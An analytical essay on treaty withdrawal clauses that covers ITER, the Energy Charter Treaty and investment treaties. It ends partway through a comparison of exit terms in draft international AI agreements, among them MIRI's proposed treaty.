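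Once the Agreement has been in force for ten years, a member may notify the depositary, the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency, that it intends to withdraw (Article 26(1)). The right to give notice opened on 24 October 2017. Because of the year-end rule in Article 26(4), no member could have left before 31 December 2018.

The ten-year bar on withdrawal probably came from the construction schedule. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2006) reprints the negotiators' plan, which allowed ten years for construction, twenty for operation and five for deactivation, the shutdown work before France dismantles the machine. These periods add up to the Agreement's initial duration of 35 years. Under that plan, no member could have given notice until the machine was finished.

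Construction began only in 2010, and the target for the first plasma slipped from 2018 to 2025. In 2024 the project moved the end of assembly from 2025 to 2035, according to EU auditors quoted in Science|Business' *Changes in the scope and milestones for ITER*. The right to leave opened about 18 years before the members expect to finish the machine. If the Agreement had barred notice until the end of assembly, members still could not give notice today, but governments might have refused to sign such a clause because other members' delays would have extended their own commitment.

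Even so, the term was long by the standards of elected governments. An American president who took office in January 2009 could not have given notice at any point in two full terms. Donald Trump took office 277 days before parties could first give notice. If he had given notice that day, the United States would have left on 31 December 2018, 751 days before his successor's inauguration.

### The member that cannot leave

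Article 26(1) gives the right to withdraw to "any Party other than the Host Party", which excludes Euratom, the host. Euratom pays 45.46 per cent of the construction cost, and the other six parties pay 9.09 per cent each. Euratom must also provide the land and bring water, electricity and roads to the site at its own expense. The other members could in principle replace a partner that makes magnets, but they could not move a half-built nuclear installation. Euratom can lawfully leave only by ending the whole Agreement, which requires the consent of all seven parties and enough money for decommissioning.

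The ban applies to Euratom but not to the states that take part through it. Britain's participation in ITER ended when it left Euratom after Brexit. Britain did not have to give notice under Article 26 because it had never itself been a party to the Agreement. According to the ITER Organization's *ITER Members*, the project honours existing contracts with British companies and institutes but signs no new ones. Switzerland also took part through Euratom's programmes from 2014 to 2020, dropped out, and returned on 1 January 2026.

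Britain took part in ITER through Euratom, so the exit clause that applied to it was in a different treaty. Euratom's share of the cost stayed the same when Britain left, so its remaining members had to cover any gap. This gave ITER's other six members some protection from Brexit that they would not have had if Britain had joined directly.

### Expiry in 2042

A hostile government can also wait for the Agreement to end. The 35-year term ends in October 2042, and its last five years are for deactivation unless France agrees to a shorter period. Under Article 24, the Council may extend the Agreement by up to ten years in total, but only unanimously and at least six years before it expires. The Council therefore has until October 2036 to decide, and a single member could block an extension.

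The delays have made this veto much more powerful. The project was originally planned to end in 2042, but the auditors now put the end at 2059. The Council can grant an extension only until 2052. Continuing to 2059 would need an amendment, which the Council must recommend unanimously and all seven parties must ratify. Without an extension, deactivation would begin in October 2037, about two years after the end of assembly.

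The deadline of 24 October 2036 also falls 11 days before an American presidential election. A president hostile to ITER could refuse the extension, and a friendlier successor would take office after the deadline. The seven members could presumably still amend the Agreement after that, but they would again need every party's consent. Article 24 protects members from an endless commitment, but it also lets each of them end the project without giving notice or paying anything extra.

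### A withdrawal in January 2029

If an American president took office on 20 January 2029 and gave notice two days later, American membership would end on 31 December 2030, 708 days after the notice. The next president would take office 751 days after membership ended, too late to revoke the notice.

The 2006 documents give each member's share of the costs in ITER units of account, and a thousand units equal one million US dollars at January 1989 prices. The table converts the shares to dollars and applies Article 26(2) to the example.

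| Phase | American share in 2006 | After withdrawal in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 9.09%, or $325 million (1989 prices) | Still owed, less what it has already contributed |
| Operation, 20 years | 13%, or $24.4 million a year (1989 prices) | Not owed |
| Deactivation | 13%, or €36.5 million (2001 prices) | Not owed |
| Decommissioning | 13%, or €68.9 million (2001 prices) | Not owed, because operation would not have begun |

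The negotiators counted the organisation's staff, management and research during the building years as construction costs, along with the machine itself. The United States paid €61 million in cash in 2024, according to the ITER Organization (2025). If it kept paying at that rate, it would contribute about €120 million during 2029 and 2030 and roughly €300 million more between its exit and the end of 2035. It would also owe any parts it had not yet delivered. The American project office expects to finish its hardware in December 2035, so American factories would have to keep supplying the project for five years after the country left.

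The president would still save money by taking the United States out of ITER. Twenty years of operation would cost the country $489 million at 1989 prices, 50 per cent more than its construction share. A member that pays 10 per cent of operating costs, such as India, would also save more than its whole construction share by avoiding those costs. If a member left, the others would have to cover its share of operating costs or run the machine less.

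Under Article 26(2), a member that leaves during operation must also pay "its agreed share" of decommissioning costs. This sounds like the full amount, but the negotiators' notes limit it to the liability that has built up by the date the withdrawal takes effect. Members pay into a decommissioning fund every year during operation, so one that left after five of the twenty years might owe about a quarter of its share. But much of the cost arises as soon as the fuel makes the structure radioactive, so the others could argue that an early leaver owes far more.

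The notes also say that if the members dismantled ITER before it became radioactive, they would share the cost in the same proportions as construction costs. The notes do not say whether a state that had already left would have to pay its share. A government that left in 2030 could expect a dispute over whether it owed anything if the project collapsed in 2034.

Withdrawal would save the United States money, but it would lose its seat on the Council and its place in the experiments. ITER's members receive all the scientific results and can use all the inventions from the project, though most pay only about a tenth of the cost each. The loss would be limited, because Article 10 requires the organisation to publish its results or make them widely available after a reasonable period, and licences that a member already holds continue after it leaves. Licences that it has granted also continue,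 so the other members could keep using American inventions.

### A debt in magnets

Nine-tenths of the members' contributions are parts, systems and buildings, not money. Each member has a domestic agency that orders its parts from industry, mostly at home, and ITER credits the member with a fixed value for each part regardless of what it cost. The 2006 allocation made the United States the sole supplier of the central solenoid, the stack of magnets in the middle of the machine. The solenoid was valued at $39.6 million at 1989 prices, and Japan was to make its superconducting cable.

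A member that leaves before delivering a part therefore owes an object that perhaps no other company has learned to make. Under the 2006 documents, a domestic agency that cannot deliver must agree on a recovery plan with ITER's Director-General. If they cannot agree, the agency must pay what it costs the organisation to obtain the part, including administrative costs. The draft financial rules also let a member give up supplying a part in exceptional circumstances if the Council agrees and the member pays for a replacement. In both cases the member owes the actual cost of the replacement, which may be many times the fixed value.

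These rules carry less weight than the treaty. The replacement procedure is in a "common understanding", which the governments said they intended to apply, and the 2006 financial rules were only a draft. The Council has since adopted its own regulations on contributions in kind, according to the ITER Organization's *Rules and regulations*. The Agreement does not explicitly require a departing member to pay cash in place of undelivered parts.

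Article 20(5) leaves a larger gap by providing that nothing in the Agreement requires a member to transfer equipment or technology contrary to its own export control laws. A hostile government could use those laws to block a shipment of magnets and claim that it had not breached the Agreement. The other members could answer that it must then pay for a replacement, and that using the exception to escape a debt would be bad faith, but the text does not settle the dispute.

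It is also unclear how much of the growth in costs since 2006 a departing member must bear. The member automatically bears any increase in the cost of parts, because it owes the parts themselves rather than a sum of money. The increase can be large, as the American case shows. *Estimated Cost of US Contribution to ITER* (2005) reports that the US Department of Energy raised its estimate from $513 million to $924 million at 2002 prices, and added $198 million for price rises during construction. The Congressional Research Service's *ITER* puts American contributions from 2007 to 2023 at more than $2.9 billion in inflation-adjusted dollars, with more than a decade of work still to come.

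A leaver's cash obligation is harder to determine, because Article 26(2) protects its "contribution to the construction cost" without giving a figure. Article 8 ties contributions to the 2006 documents, which the Council may update unanimously. A departing government could argue that it owes only its share of the 2006 estimate, while the remaining members could claim one-eleventh of the actual cost. The remaining members have the better argument for increases before the exit, because the Council needs unanimity to change the total budget, so the leaver must have accepted each increase. The leaver could reasonably refuse to pay for later increases, since it would have had no vote on them.

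Under Article 26(5), the ITER Organization documents the details of a withdrawal "in consultation with" the departing member, which presumably means listing the parts and payments still due. The provision does not let the Organization set the amount if the member disagrees.

### When a member stops delivering

A government that dislikes ITER may find it easier to stay and do little than to withdraw. Unlike the CERN Convention, the ITER Agreement has no article on expelling a member or suspending the vote of one in arrears. Article 6 requires voting weights to reflect contributions, but changing the voting system takes a unanimous decision, so a member that stopped paying could block any attempt to reduce its vote.

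For ordinary decisions during construction, Euratom has three votes and each other member has one, and a proposal needs six of the nine, so one hostile member cannot block the annual budget. But the Council needs unanimity to change the total budget, appoint a Director-General or admit a new member. A state that has given notice could therefore veto the entry of its replacement until its withdrawal takes effect.

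Under the general law of treaties, the other parties can unanimously suspend or end a treaty in relation to a state that has committed a material breach. Removing an ITER member this way would not supply the magnets it had failed to deliver.

Article 25 provides only a weak way to settle a claim. The sides first consult each other. If that fails, either can ask the chair of the Council to mediate, or another Council member if the chair's own country is involved. The meeting must start within 30 days of the request and end within 60 days after that. The mediator then recommends a non-binding solution. The dispute goes to arbitration only if both sides agree.

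A claim against the United States for an undelivered magnet could thus lead to a recommendation in about three months, but the process would end there. National courts would offer little help, because under Article 15 members keep any immunity they have in their own courts and those of other states. The construction debt is legally binding, but the organisation would depend on a later American government to honour it.

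### Members' conduct since 2017

ITER still listed all seven founding members on 1 January 2026, more than eight years after the right to withdraw opened, and none is known to have given notice. Trump withdrew the United States from the Paris Agreement in both of his terms and twice gave notice of withdrawal from the WHO, but he did not withdraw it from ITER in his first term, and it was still a member almost a year into his second.

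Legal membership does not show how much each member is contributing. The table gives the organisation's figures for 2024. The last column compares the value of the parts and other in-kind contributions each member had delivered by the end of that year with its approximate allocation in 2006. The comparison is rough because the Council may have changed some allocations since 2006 and the credits can include seconded staff.

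| Member | Cash in 2024 (€ million) | In kind in 2024 ($ million, 1989 prices) | In kind to end of 2024 | Share of 2006 allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euratom | 160.3 | 66.3 | 656.9 | 66% |
| China | 60.9 | 15.1 | 190.0 | 79% |
| India | 40.1 | 10.0 | 184.8 | 76% |
| Japan | 24.2 | 2.3 | 357.6 | 74% |
| South Korea | 38.9 | 3.7 | 174.2 | 72% |
| Russia | 24.8 | 2.8 | 133.0 | 55% |
| United States | 61.3 | 6.7 | 110.4 | 46% |

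Russia stayed in ITER after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and the other members kept working with it. In 2024 it still paid cash and delivered parts, though it was further behind on its allocation than any member except the United States. Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear company, says in its newsletter that Russia is to supply 25 systems and presents the project as a model of cooperation.

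In May 2025 three members of the European Parliament asked the European Commission what it planned to do to end Russian participation, according to Leave Russia's *International Thermonuclear Experimental Reactor*. The Commission had few options because the Agreement has no expulsion clause, Russia was still contributing, and Euratom may not leave. Even a case for material breach would have needed the support of China and India. The rules that prevent a hostile government from wrecking the project also make it hard for the partners to remove a government they would prefer to exclude.

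The United States has been the least steady member. It left the design phase in 1998 and returned in 2003, and Congress cut almost all of the country's ITER funding for 2008 two months after the Agreement entered into force. The Department of Energy had until 2 May 2016 to report to Congress on whether the country should remain in ITER, according to Physics Today's *ITER costs are pinned down with caveats*. Congress asked for this report even though the minimum term barred the United States from giving notice until almost 18 months after that deadline.

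The United States stayed, and American funding recovered. For the 2024 fiscal year Congress approved $240 million, about 30 per cent of the government's fusion research budget. American cash payments that year were second only to Euratom's. The low figure for American parts may partly reflect when those parts are due, so it does not prove reluctance. But a member can fall years behind on deliveries without triggering any penalty in the Agreement.

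### Whether the clause or the hardware holds members in

The minimum participation term cannot explain why the members have stayed since October 2017, because it had expired by then. The construction costs that a member would still owe after withdrawing may have helped keep them in. An official who wants to stay can tell a sceptical minister that leaving before the machine is finished would save little on construction. But nobody can force a member to pay, and a government determined to leave could dispute the amount for years.

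The hardware probably matters more. The ITER Organization's *2024 Financial Report* (2025) lists €8.61 billion of property, plant and equipment at the end of 2024. A member cannot recover what it has spent on a magnet that is already part of the machine, and the magnet is of little use to it elsewhere. Most of the money also goes to companies in the member's own country, which would lose orders if it left. A member that left after paying for most of its share of the construction would give up the experiments just before they began.

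Britain and Switzerland are partial exceptions, since both dropped out although their companies and researchers had worked on ITER. But their participation depended on their wider relations with the EU, so their exits are weak evidence of how strongly a direct member feels tied to the project. No government has yet come to power determined to leave ITER, so it is also untested whether sunk costs would keep such a government in.

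The exit clause is weakest once the machine is running, when leaving would save a member the most and the hardware should give it less reason to stay. By then the parts will be in place, and members' annual payments will mainly cover staff, energy, fuel and maintenance at the site in France. A member that left after five years of operation would owe nothing more for construction if it had delivered its share, and would avoid 15 years of running costs. For the United States, those running costs would be $367 million at 1989 prices, more than its whole construction share, while it would owe at most €68.9 million at 2001 prices for decommissioning.

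## Investment treaties: long terms, long after-effects and what states will accept

Investment treaties are some of the slowest agreements for states to leave. Governments that sign them promise not to seize or mistreat foreign investors' property, and most of these treaties let an investor bring a claim against the host government before an international tribunal. Mines, pipelines and power stations take decades to pay for themselves, so investors want promises that a later government cannot quickly cancel. Most investment treaties are bilateral, so they end when either state leaves. Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements* explains that many of them still protect existing investments for another 10, 15 or 20 years. This obligation survives withdrawal, like the construction costs that a state would still owe after leaving ITER, but it has a fixed length and private companies can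 enforce it.

### The Energy Charter Treaty

The best-known case is the Energy Charter Treaty of 1994, which protects energy investors in some fifty states. Western governments wanted it mainly for their companies in the oil and gas fields of the former Soviet bloc.

Under Article 47 of the Energy Charter Treaty, a member may give notice of withdrawal once the treaty has been in force for it for five years. The withdrawal takes effect one year after the depositary receives the notice. The treaty then continues for 20 years to cover investments that existed when the withdrawal took effect, including both foreign investments in the departing state and its own companies' investments in the other members.

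Italy was the first member to leave. It gave notice at the end of 2014, long after its five-year minimum term had ended, and its membership ended on 1 January 2016. In 2014 Rockhopper, a small British oil company, bought the firm that held the rights to Ombrina Mare, an undeveloped oil field in the Adriatic. The Italian parliament restored a ban on drilling near the coast in December 2015, and the government refused Rockhopper a production licence in late January 2016. Rockhopper could still bring a claim because it had invested before Italy left the treaty.

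In August 2022 a tribunal ordered Italy to pay about €190 million plus interest. An annulment committee cancelled the whole award in June 2025 because one arbitrator had failed to disclose information. It did not decide whether Italy had broken the treaty, and the company said it would bring the claim again. Italy remains open to such claims over older investments until January 2036.

| Member | Notice | Effective date | Older investments protected until |
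|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | December 2014 | January 2016 | January 2036 |
| France, Germany and Poland | December 2022 | December 2023 | December 2043 |
| United Kingdom | April 2024 | April 2025 | April 2045 |
| European Union | June 2024 | June 2025 | June 2045 |

Several other EU states, including Spain and the Netherlands, left. They mainly objected that the treaty protected fossil fuel companies against climate policy.

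The EU states then tried to remove the 20-year rule from their relations with one another. The EU's Court of Justice had ruled in 2021 that an investor from one member state could not use the treaty's arbitration rules against another member state. In June 2024 the EU and all its member states except Hungary declared that the 20-year rule could not support such claims either, and they initialled an agreement to the same effect. They had taken a similar approach in 2020, when they agreed to end most of the bilateral treaties among themselves, along with the obligations that would have survived those treaties.

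Only some of the treaty's members agreed to this, and the rule benefits investors, who had no say. Most arbitral tribunals have declined to follow the EU court on this point. The declaration also does not affect claims by companies from outside the EU, such as British, Swiss or Japanese ones, so a government that left to escape all claims must still wait about twenty years.

### Whether the after-effect kept members in

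No member followed Italy out for almost eight years, but this is poor evidence that the 20-year rule held the others back, because few governments had yet decided they wanted to leave.

The events of 2022 provide a better test. That June the members of the Energy Charter Treaty agreed in outline on a reform under which the EU and Britain would have stopped protecting existing fossil fuel investments after about ten years. A state that left would have to protect investors from outside the EU for 20 years. Staying would have ended protection for existing fossil fuel investments sooner, but France, Germany, Poland and others still chose to leave. They had other reasons to do so, since leaving also ended protection for all new energy investments and let ministers say that they had broken with the treaty.

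The rule may even give a government that has already decided to leave a reason to hurry. The 20 years begin when withdrawal takes effect, so each year of delay postpones the end of the obligation by a year and brings that year's new investments under protection. ITER's construction debt has the opposite effect, because a member that stays reduces the debt with every delivery.

The rule is also a weak deterrent because the government that leaves pays little of the cost. Italy gave notice under Matteo Renzi, and the award came almost eight years later, when Mario Draghi was prime minister. Politicians can benefit much sooner. Huikuri and Shim describe how Rafael Correa campaigned for Ecuador's presidency on a promise to leave all its bilateral investment treaties. They credit his campaign and the start of the withdrawals with winning him an overwhelming majority in parliament.

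The surviving obligation also does not help a successor government that wants the country to stay, because it begins only when membership has ended. After the first five years, a government hostile to the Energy Charter Treaty can withdraw its country on one year's notice, the same period as for the International Criminal Court.

Two new governments took office in time to revoke their countries' withdrawals, but neither did so. Donald Tusk became Polish prime minister in December 2023, about two weeks before Poland's withdrawal took effect. In Britain, Labour won power in July 2024 with almost ten months of the notice period left. By then the treaty had little support among the main parties in either country.

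Long after-effects have not stopped states from ending bilateral investment treaties. Huikuri and Shim count 176 cases between 1995 and 2021 in which one state ended such a treaty without the other's agreement, including 75 by India, 25 by Ecuador and 21 by Indonesia. That is few compared with the more than 2,500 treaties they examined. They suggest that exits remain rare because of wider costs, such as investors moving their money elsewhere. States would face these costs even if no obligations survived, so the rarity of exit does not show that long after-effects deter it.

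### Windows that open once in a decade

Unlike the other cases, some investment treaties run for a fixed first term and then renew automatically unless one side gives notice during a short period before the term ends. Lawyers call this tacit renewal. A government that misses the notice period has to wait for the next one to withdraw.

The 2008 treaty between Oman and the Belgium–Luxembourg Economic Union has a 12-month window for ending it, after which both sides are committed for another 20 years. South Africa faced a similar timetable when it announced in September 2012 that it would not renew its own treaty with Belgium and Luxembourg, which was due to expire the following March. The decision was political, but the treaty's term determined when it could take effect.

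A renewal window can protect membership against a hostile government better than a notice period of the same length, if the drafters choose the dates well. Suppose a treaty starts on 1 March 2029, runs for 12 years at a time, and allows notice only between 1 March and 1 September of the last year. A US president who takes office in January 2037 could give notice only between March and September 2040. Membership would end on 1 March 2041, so the next president, who takes office on 20 January, would have 40 days to revoke the notice. A president who takes office in January 2041 could not give notice, because the next window opens in March 2052. Since 12 years is exactly three presidential terms, every later window would fall at the same point in a term and leave the next president the same 40 days to revoke.

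The arrangement fits only one country's election calendar. It also binds friendly governments that only want better terms, which is why renewal windows have a bad reputation among governments trying to reform their investment treaties. A window may also provoke some exits. A government with doubts about a treaty can put off the decision if it can leave next year, but it may give notice as a precaution if it will get no other chance for 12 years.

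### What 2,536 treaties contain

Bilateral investment treaties are numerous enough to show what exit clauses states will accept. Huikuri and Shim collected the texts of 2,536 treaties signed between 1959 and 2018 and sorted 2,519 of them by type of exit clause. Only 78 (3 per cent) let a state leave at any time. In 1,235 (49 per cent), a state may leave at any time after a first term. The treaty between Gabon and Turkey, for example, has a first term of ten years and a notice period of one year. Another 884 (35 per cent) have renewal windows.

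They then calculated an "effective commitment period" for each treaty, which is the number of years it would bind a state that ratified it and tried to leave the next day. This is the sum of the initial term, the notice period and the time that obligations survive after withdrawal. The results range from six months to 51 years. The table applies the same calculation to other treaties.

| Treaty | Minimum participation term | Notice period | Surviving obligation | Total |
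|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Criminal Court | None | 1 year | Cooperation in older cases, no fixed length | 1 year |
| Paris Agreement | 3 years | 1 year | None | 4 years |
| ITER, founding members | 10 years | 1 to 2 years | Construction costs, no fixed length | Just over 11 years |
| Energy Charter Treaty | 5 years | 1 year | 20 years | 26 years |

The total is a fair measure of how long a treaty protects an investor, but a much poorer measure of how long a state must remain a member. Twenty of the Energy Charter Treaty's 26 years come after membership has ended. The ITER agreement's total is less than half as long, but the agreement kept its founding members in for almost twice as many years.

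Huikuri and Shim ask why the same government accepts a long commitment with one treaty partner and a short one with another. They start from a dilemma for rich states, whose companies invest abroad. These states want to bind the governments that receive the investment, but a treaty binds both sides equally. Germany, for example, faced a costly claim when it phased out nuclear power, and Australia faced one when it introduced plain cigarette packets. An investing country may also start to receive investment from its partners as they grow richer.

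The dilemma is sharper for democracies, since their governments cannot predict which voters they will have to satisfy in ten years. The two authors therefore expected democracies to insist on long commitments when they feared the partner would seize property, which is more likely in an autocracy, and otherwise to keep exit easy for themselves. A negotiator told the authors that countries push for stricter clauses when they think a partner's institutions are weak.

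The data fit this account. The study treated the state with the larger economy in each pair as the investor and scored both states' democracy from 0 to 10. Of the 2,235 treaties with scores for both sides, the largest group, 943, were between a democratic investor and an autocratic recipient. Democratic investors agreed to shorter commitments with more democratic recipients, while autocratic investors showed no such pattern.

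The effect is modest, however, for treaties whose commitments can last for decades. The published coefficients imply that a fully democratic investor would accept a commitment about 2.7 years shorter with a fully democratic partner than with a fully autocratic one. The estimate also uses only 1,287 treaties, about half of those collected, because the others lack some of the necessary data.

The study is therefore only mildly encouraging for anyone who wants democracies to commit to one another for long periods. Democracies accept long terms most readily when they distrust the other side. But the difference is small enough that other motives can outweigh it, and CERN's mostly democratic founders accepted a seven-year term.

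Experience has made governments more cautious. For each investment claim a state had faced, its later treaties bound it for about 12 weeks less, so ten claims would shorten the commitment by more than two years. Many governments signed their early treaties without fully understanding the risk, and the first claims surprised them. The Netherlands, once a champion of strict treaties, has rewritten its model text to leave more room for regulation. Some of the longest commitments in the data may therefore reflect what states will sign when they do not expect to pay, which is a poor guide to projects that charge their members every year.

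### Typical lengths in other kinds of treaty

Outside investment, long delays are much rarer. Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, studied a random sample of 142 treaties registered with the United Nations. According to Helfer, 60 per cent had an exit clause, and the most common notice periods were 12 and six months. Human rights treaties almost always had an exit clause, while more than half of the security treaties had none.

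Their main finding is that longer notice periods are associated with enforcement problems, and longer minimum participation terms with commitment problems. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences* (Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger, 2020) describes the study as covering 86 agreements. That is probably the number with an exit clause, since it is about 60 per cent of the 142 in the sample. Eighty-six is a small number for comparing the lengths of notice periods and terms, and most of the treaties in the sample had only two parties.

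Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, found withdrawal provisions in 70 per cent of a random sample of agreements. About 19 per cent had escape clauses, which let a state suspend its duties temporarily without leaving, and some agreements had both. Only 13 agreements, about 6 per cent, had no withdrawal provision, escape clause or end date.

End dates are very common. In *(Re)discovering the continent* (2016), the opening chapter of the same book, Koremenos reports that the typical agreement in the sample lasts for a limited time, as do more than 80 per cent of the economic ones. This runs against the view that states make their promises credible by binding themselves indefinitely. Many prefer to commit for a known period and then decide again. An end date can also put a joint project at risk, because one member can block an extension, as under the Agreement on ITER.

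### Whether a long delay puts states off joining

There are good theoretical reasons to share Helfer's view that overly strict exit terms put some states off joining. *Insuring the weak*, by Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans, describes one way this could happen. In its model, a weak state gains something from joining an organisation, but the majority may later adopt a policy that benefits itself and harms the weak state by an equal amount. If the weak state can leave freely, the majority must keep that harm smaller than the state's original gain, or the state will leave. The right to leave therefore protects the state even if it never uses it.

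Their model assumes that exit is immediate, but a delay would increase the losses of a state that wants to leave. Suppose membership is worth 10 a year to a small state, and the majority adopts a policy that lowers that value by 14, so the state loses 4 a year. It loses 4 in total if it must give one year's notice and 40 if it must give ten. A state that foresees this will refuse to join, or ask for a shorter delay or a veto.

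Daßler and colleagues tested part of the argument on organisations founded between 1945 and 2014. Exit clauses were more common where members decide by majority or by weighted votes than where each member has a veto. The study did not examine how long a delay the clauses impose, so it supports the logic but does not show how long a delay weak states will tolerate.

Peacock and colleagues' findings seem to contradict all this. They coded the notice periods in 619 environmental agreements, treated signatures as links in a network of states and agreements, and estimated what made a state sign another agreement between 2004 and 2014. Total signatures rose from 5,158 to 6,355 over that period. The table shows the odds that a state would sign, relative to the odds for an agreement with exactly 12 months' notice.

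| Notice period | Share of agreements | Odds of signing, first model | Odds of signing, second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 12 months | About 2% | 10.7 times as high | 7.6 times as high |
| Exactly 12 months | About 34% | Baseline | Baseline |
| Less than 12 months | Just over a quarter | About one-sixth | About one-seventh |
| None stated | About 36% | A little over half | A little under half |

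One explanation is that a long notice period reassures each state that the others will not suddenly drop out. This matters in environmental treaties, where a country can benefit from cleaner air or larger fish stocks while others pay for them.

The size of the effect is uncertain because two per cent of 619 is only about a dozen agreements, so a few popular ones could produce most of the result. The same method gave the opposite result for 1994–2004, when states were significantly less likely to sign agreements with more than 12 months' notice. The paper concludes that the effect changed over time, but it is at least as likely that a dozen agreements are too few to give a reliable result.

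Investment treaties also differ from a shared laboratory or reactor in how much a longer notice period burdens a state. Peacock and colleagues argue that agreeing to 24 months' notice is little more burdensome than agreeing to 12, and they add that states do not always perform their duties before they leave. If so, states have little reason to avoid a long notice period. In a project with annual contributions, however, each extra year of notice means another year's payment.

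In the same study, agreements that allowed sanctions or the loss of treaty rights for non-compliance had about one-seventh the odds of attracting a signature that other agreements had. Agreements that gave members more room to adjust their duties without leaving were much more likely to be signed. In these data, states were much more wary of penalties than of waiting periods, so a delay that members could enforce might deter more states than the existing delays do.

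Familiarity also affected which notice periods states accepted. A state's odds of signing an agreement with a given notice period were twice as high if it had already signed four such agreements as if it had signed only one. Peacock and colleagues think the officials who advise on treaties prefer clauses they have approved before. An unusual notice period may therefore meet some resistance simply because it is new, whatever its length.

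The study leaves out minimum participation terms, on the grounds that states rarely want to leave soon after signing. That is reasonable for most environmental agreements, but in a joint project the early years matter most, because the members are still building the facility and a new government can still save most of the cost by leaving.

All these studies share a deeper problem, because states choose the exit clause and then choose whether to sign. Negotiators may write a long delay into a treaty because the states they have in mind already want it, and the treaty may then attract many signatures for the same reason. Peacock and colleagues looked separately at states that had joined agreements already in force and found similar results. This reduces the problem, since most of those states would have had no part in writing the clause, but they still chose agreements that suited them.

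Huikuri and Shim faced the same difficulty in another form, since fewer than one in five pairs of states has ever signed an investment treaty. They first estimated how likely each pair was to sign in a given year, using the size of the richer economy and the number of treaties that the poorer state's neighbours were signing. They then adjusted for that likelihood when comparing commitment periods. The adjustment made no detectable difference, but its margin of error was very wide. The method also cannot measure how many negotiations failed because one side demanded 30 years, since an unsigned treaty has no exit clause to record.

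The economic model in *International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit* (2018) supports Helfer's point that states cooperate less from the start when a partner may leave. By the same reasoning, a delay that makes exit less likely should allow a more ambitious project, if enough states still join.

A state that joins an investment treaty cannot know how many claims it will face or how large they will be, and governments that learned this from experience asked for shorter commitments. CERN and ITER suggest how to get states to accept long terms and long after-effects. Each member of a CERN programme or of ITER can veto a rise in total spending, which should make a long commitment easier to accept.

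## Exit clauses in drafts for joint AI projects and AI treaties

No group of governments has yet signed a treaty to build the most advanced AI together, or to stop one another from building it. Researchers have drafted agreements of both kinds, but most of the drafts leave out how a member would withdraw.

Two of the proposals would restrict AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants governments to prevent the creation of superintelligence, wrote a full draft treaty with commentary, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers how an agreement that caps the computing power used to train AI models should end.

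The other three propose building AI jointly. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a plain-English treaty for a project led by the United States and its allies. AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than human experts. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), written for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, sets out a plan for a European laboratory. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo published by an Oxford research centre, proposes that mid-sized economies pool their chips, data and researchers.

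Notice periods serve different purposes in treaties that restrict AI and in joint AI projects. Members of a treaty fear that a state will leave to train a model the others have agreed not to train. The notice period gives them warning, and how useful that warning is depends on how quickly the departing state could build something dangerous. In a joint project, members rely on one another's money, chips and staff. The notice period keeps those contributions coming and gives a later government the chance to revoke the notice.

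| Draft | Duration | Minimum participation term | Notice period | Grounds for leaving | Duties on leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft (restricts) | Unlimited | None | 12 months | "Extraordinary events" | Give up large chip clusters and chipmaking machines |
| Finke (restricts) | 5 years, then new terms, 2 more years or an end | None | 4 months | Extraordinary events | None proposed |
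| Forethought (builds, and restricts members) | Until 2045 or five years after AGI, whichever is sooner | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Petropoulos and colleagues (builds) | Silent | Seven years of funding, as an inspiration | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Abecassis and colleagues (builds) | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |

### A notice year spent giving up chips

MIRI's draft would ban large training runs and gather nearly all AI chips into declared sites that international inspectors can monitor. The rules on declared sites would apply to any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in mid-2025.

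A member may leave under Article XV if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give 12 months' notice. During that year it must help the other members certify that it will be unable to develop or deploy dangerous AI after it leaves. This includes moving its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking machines to a place outside its territory that the treaty's Executive Council approves, or making them permanently inoperable.

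Article XII lets members act against any country, whether it is a member, has withdrawn or never joined, if there is credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence. Members should normally try measures such as sanctions first, but the article also permits cyberattacks and military strikes on AI hardware.

The drafters acknowledge that requiring a withdrawing state to surrender its chips goes beyond any earlier withdrawal clause they readily found. The requirement is stricter than ITER's rule that a departing member still owes its construction costs, because the state must surrender the chips while it is still a member. A government that wants to leave to build advanced AI would more likely keep the chips it needs and break the treaty. A government willing to surrender its chips would gain little by leaving, since it would end up with fewer than it had as a member. Hardly any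 government would therefore have a reason to use Article XV as written. Its main effect would be to give the other members an early and visible breach to respond to.

The surrender of chips also causes trouble for a successor government that wants to stay in the treaty. Article XV does not mention revocation, so the general rule would let the successor revoke the withdrawal notice until the last day. By then, its predecessor might have shipped the country's chips abroad or destroyed them, because the draft sets no timetable for the surrender within the 12 months. If the draft required a withdrawing country to switch off its chips under seal at once but give them up only in the final weeks, the other parties would have much the same protection, and the successor could turn the chips back on.

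In an online discussion of the draft, one of its authors wrote that the team had no particular expertise on withdrawal, did not have much confidence in the specific terms and expected heavy negotiation over them. The author thought the clause would matter less than the wider situation, in which members would have chips to run existing models, while a country outside would struggle to get any and would risk having members disrupt its AI work.

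That argument is plausible for most countries, but weaker for the United States and China, which would have the most chips when they joined. The commentary suggests three ways to make leaving harder for them:

- The two countries could install kill switches in each other's chip clusters.
- New chips could carry hardware locks that need regular approval from several members.
- Members could place important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could seize or destroy it if its owner left.

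None of these depends on the leaving government's cooperation. But a kill switch could also be used against a country that has no plans to leave, so each side would have to trust the other with much of its economy. The drafters left all three out and kept to what they call minimal deterrence. They also estimate that chip controls secure against a capable state would take another two to five years to develop.

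Other articles limit the chips and chipmaking machines a member could build up before it leaves. The Executive Council must agree by consensus before one member sells chipmaking machines to another, and it must consider the risk that the buyer will withdraw. It may also cap yearly production of AI chips to prevent stockpiling for use after an exit.

### Where "extraordinary events" comes from

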